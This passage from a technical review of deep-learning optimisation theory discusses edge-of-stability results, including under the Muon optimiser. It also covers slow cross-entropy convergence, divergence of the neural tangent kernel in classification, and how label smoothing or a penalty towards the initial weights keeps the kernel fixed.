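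The two papers disagree about small batches. Cai and colleagues found no edge of stability below a certain batch size, where their simulations stayed stable at every learning rate they tried. Meterez and colleagues found that small-batch training is also at an edge, set by noise instead of the top eigenvalue. Meterez and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size, whereas Cai and colleagues changed it by a scaling rule, so the small-batch runs in the two papers may not have been equally close to their limits.

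The newer optimiser Muon replaces all the nonzero singular values of each weight matrix's gradient with 1, which keeps the directions but discards their relative sizes. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that the usual edge disappears under Muon, and suggests that Muon's updates align poorly with the eigenvectors of the rescaled Hessian. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find that an edge remains when curvature is measured in the norm suited to Muon's updates. They trained language models of 22 million to 1 billion parameters with Muon but without momentum, and this curvature levelled off near $2/\eta$. In the 130-million-parameter runs, peak learning rates of 0.02 and 0.12 gave limits of 100 and about 17.

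For gradient descent on a one-dimensional quadratic, the loss stops falling at the same step size that makes successive updates exactly reverse direction. When the language models were trained with Muon, however, the loss could be balanced between rising and falling while successive updates were nearly perpendicular, although larger batches pushed them closer to reversal. An argument for Muon based on a single eigenvalue limit would therefore miss part of its behaviour, even with a fixed network Jacobian.

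### Cross-entropy with one example

The other departure from the proofs is the loss. Consider one training example with label 1 and one output $u$, where the model's probability for the label is $1/(1+e^{-u})$. The cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1+e^{-u})$. If the kernel has the constant value $\lambda$, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{du}{dt}=\frac{\lambda}{1+e^u}.$$

Multiplying by $1+e^u$ and integrating from $u(0)=0$ gives

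$$u+e^u=1+\lambda t .$$

For large $t$, $e^u\approx\lambda t$, so the loss is about $1/(\lambda t)$. With $\lambda=1$, the loss is 0.107 at time 10, 0.0103 at time 100 and 0.0010 at time 1,000. Squared loss with the same kernel, a starting output of 0 and a target of 1 would reach $10^{-9}$ by time 10, while cross-entropy would take about a billion units of time to reach that value.

The PL inequality fails here as the loss approaches zero. The squared gradient norm is $\lambda p^2$, where $p$ is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer, and the loss is close to $p$ when $p$ is small. The ratio of squared gradient norm to loss therefore shrinks in proportion to the loss, so no positive constant $\mu$ satisfies the inequality throughout training. A positive smallest eigenvalue doesn't prevent this, because the weak gradient comes from the loss function and not from the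 network.

The curvature of the loss, $\lambda p(1-p)$, is at most $\lambda/4$ and also tends to zero. Larger and larger steps therefore become stable, and a step size that grows in proportion to $1/p$ restores exponential decay. Adam's normalisation has a similar effect. In the one-parameter example above, updates of fixed size $\eta$ raise $u$ by $\eta$ per step, so the loss falls roughly as $e^{-\eta t}$ after $t$ steps.

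With cross-entropy and a hard label, the loss approaches zero only as the output $u$ goes to infinity. With a constant kernel, the parameters are at distance $u/\sqrt\lambda$ from their start, which grows like $\ln(\lambda t)/\sqrt\lambda$ under gradient flow. The proofs for squared loss rely on the total distance being finite, but here it grows without bound.

### Does the kernel diverge in classification?

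Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, prove this observation for two-class problems. Their theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks and a simplified kind of residual network, trained by gradient flow on cross-entropy. They assume for contradiction that the kernel stays close to its infinite-width limit forever. Because the limiting kernel is positive definite, $\lambda_{\min}$ then stays above a positive constant. The outputs on all the training inputs therefore go to infinity, whatever the labels, and so do some of the parameters. In these architectures that forces some entry of the kernel to infinity, which contradicts the assumption.

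The conclusion is that, at any finite width, there are two inputs for which the kernel at some time differs from its limit by at least

$$\frac{\lambda_0}{2n^2},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting Gram matrix. For squared loss, by contrast, the largest gap over all of training goes to zero as the width grows.

The bound is tiny, $5\times10^{-6}$ for 100 examples and $\lambda_0=0.1$, and the theorem does not give a time for the departure. A calculation with the small linear network suggests that the departure can come very late in wide networks. The relation $K=2\sqrt{1+f^2/m}$ from the previous section holds for any loss, with $f$ now the output $u$, so the kernel has grown by 10% when the output reaches $0.458\sqrt m$. With 100 units that output is 4.6, which gradient flow reaches after about 50 units of time. With 10,000 units it is 46, which takes about $4\times10^{19}$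 units of time because the output grows only logarithmically. Yu and colleagues accept that wide networks stay close to the limiting kernel early in training, and they cite earlier results for a fixed training time. For a training run of realistic length, the divergence matters mainly if the network is narrow or the optimiser lets the outputs grow quickly.

Yu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 units on six evenly spaced points on a circle with alternating labels. Over 10,000 passes at a learning rate of 0.1, the outputs kept growing in size at all six points, and the kernel moved away from its initial shape. They also trained a four-layer network of width 500 to tell odd from even MNIST digits, for 100,000 passes at a learning rate of 0.5. The kernel values at three selected points kept increasing. They state that they have not proved that the kernel itself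 goes to infinity, because their first theorem assumes the eigenvalue condition only to derive a contradiction. They also state that they have no rate of divergence.

### Conditions that restore a fixed kernel

Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, keep the outputs finite in two ways. One adds a penalty $\tfrac12\beta\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ on the distance from the initial parameters. The other uses no penalty but requires targets that give every class a positive probability, as label smoothing does when it replaces a hard label with, say, 95% and 5%. In both cases they prove that a wide network stays within order $(\log m)^c/\sqrt m$ of its linear approximation for all training times and all inputs in a bounded region, where $m$ is the width and $c$ depends on the architecture. Without the penalty, the guarantee for ordinary softmax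 outputs applies after subtracting the mean output across classes, since adding the same number to every class changes no probability.

Earlier work had found that the kernel of a network with a softmax output changes during training, even at infinite width. Plenk and colleagues avoid this by treating the softmax as part of the loss and studying the kernel of its inputs, the logits. In a toy problem with three classes, that kernel stayed constant, while the kernel computed after the softmax changed.

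In the one-example model with a penalty of $\beta=0.01$ and $\lambda=1$, the output stops growing at about 3.4, where $1/(1+e^u)=0.01u$, and the cross-entropy stops at about 0.034 instead of going to zero. With a target of 95%, the output settles at $\ln19\approx2.9$. Near that point the excess loss shrinks as $e^{-0.095t}$, so the loss again converges exponentially, but to about 0.2, the entropy of the target.

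Ordinary weight decay does not qualify, because it pulls the parameters towards zero instead of towards their starting values. Plenk and colleagues cite a proof that, under gradient flow, this weight decay drives an infinitely wide network's output to zero everywhere. This matters for transformers because AdamW also decays parameters towards zero.

The guarantee for smoothed labels is also far weaker than the example suggests. The proof uses a PL inequality for the loss as a function of the outputs, with constant $\frac{1}{2}e^{-K_0/p_{\min}}$, where $K_0$ bounds the initial total loss and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest target probability. For one example with two classes that start at equal probability, and $p_{\min}=0.05$, the constant is about $5\times10^{-7}$. For 100 such examples it is around $10^{-602}$, because the proof allows the entire initial loss to fall on a single example. The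 required width grows as the constant shrinks, so the theorem doesn't give a usable width.

Plenk and colleagues repeated the MNIST test with odd and even digits and plotted the kernel at three images. With hard labels, the kernel diverged, as Yu and colleagues had found. With label smoothing, it levelled off, but only after moving noticeably from its starting value. With the penalty at $\beta=0.01$, it stayed almost constant, even at modest width. The penalty works better here because it directly keeps the parameters close to their initial values, whereas smoothing only limits how large the outputs need to become.

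They suggest that the results extend to any architecture with the same limits and derivative bounds, citing Greg Yang's *Tensor Programs II*. That paper covers the kernel at random initialisation, and covers attention only under $1/m$ scaling, so a convergence proof for transformers would still have to show that their second derivatives shrink with width.

Text meets neither condition by default, because even the averaged targets of repeated contexts assign zero probability to most of the vocabulary. The outputs for words that never follow a given context can therefore keep falling without limit. Label smoothing or a penalty on distance from the initial weights would remove that problem, but a language model's Gram matrix would still be singular, and the unpenalised theorem requires it to be invertible. The penalised version does not, and it guarantees exponential convergence at a rate set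 by $\beta$, but to a stationary point that balances fit to the data against distance from the random initial weights.
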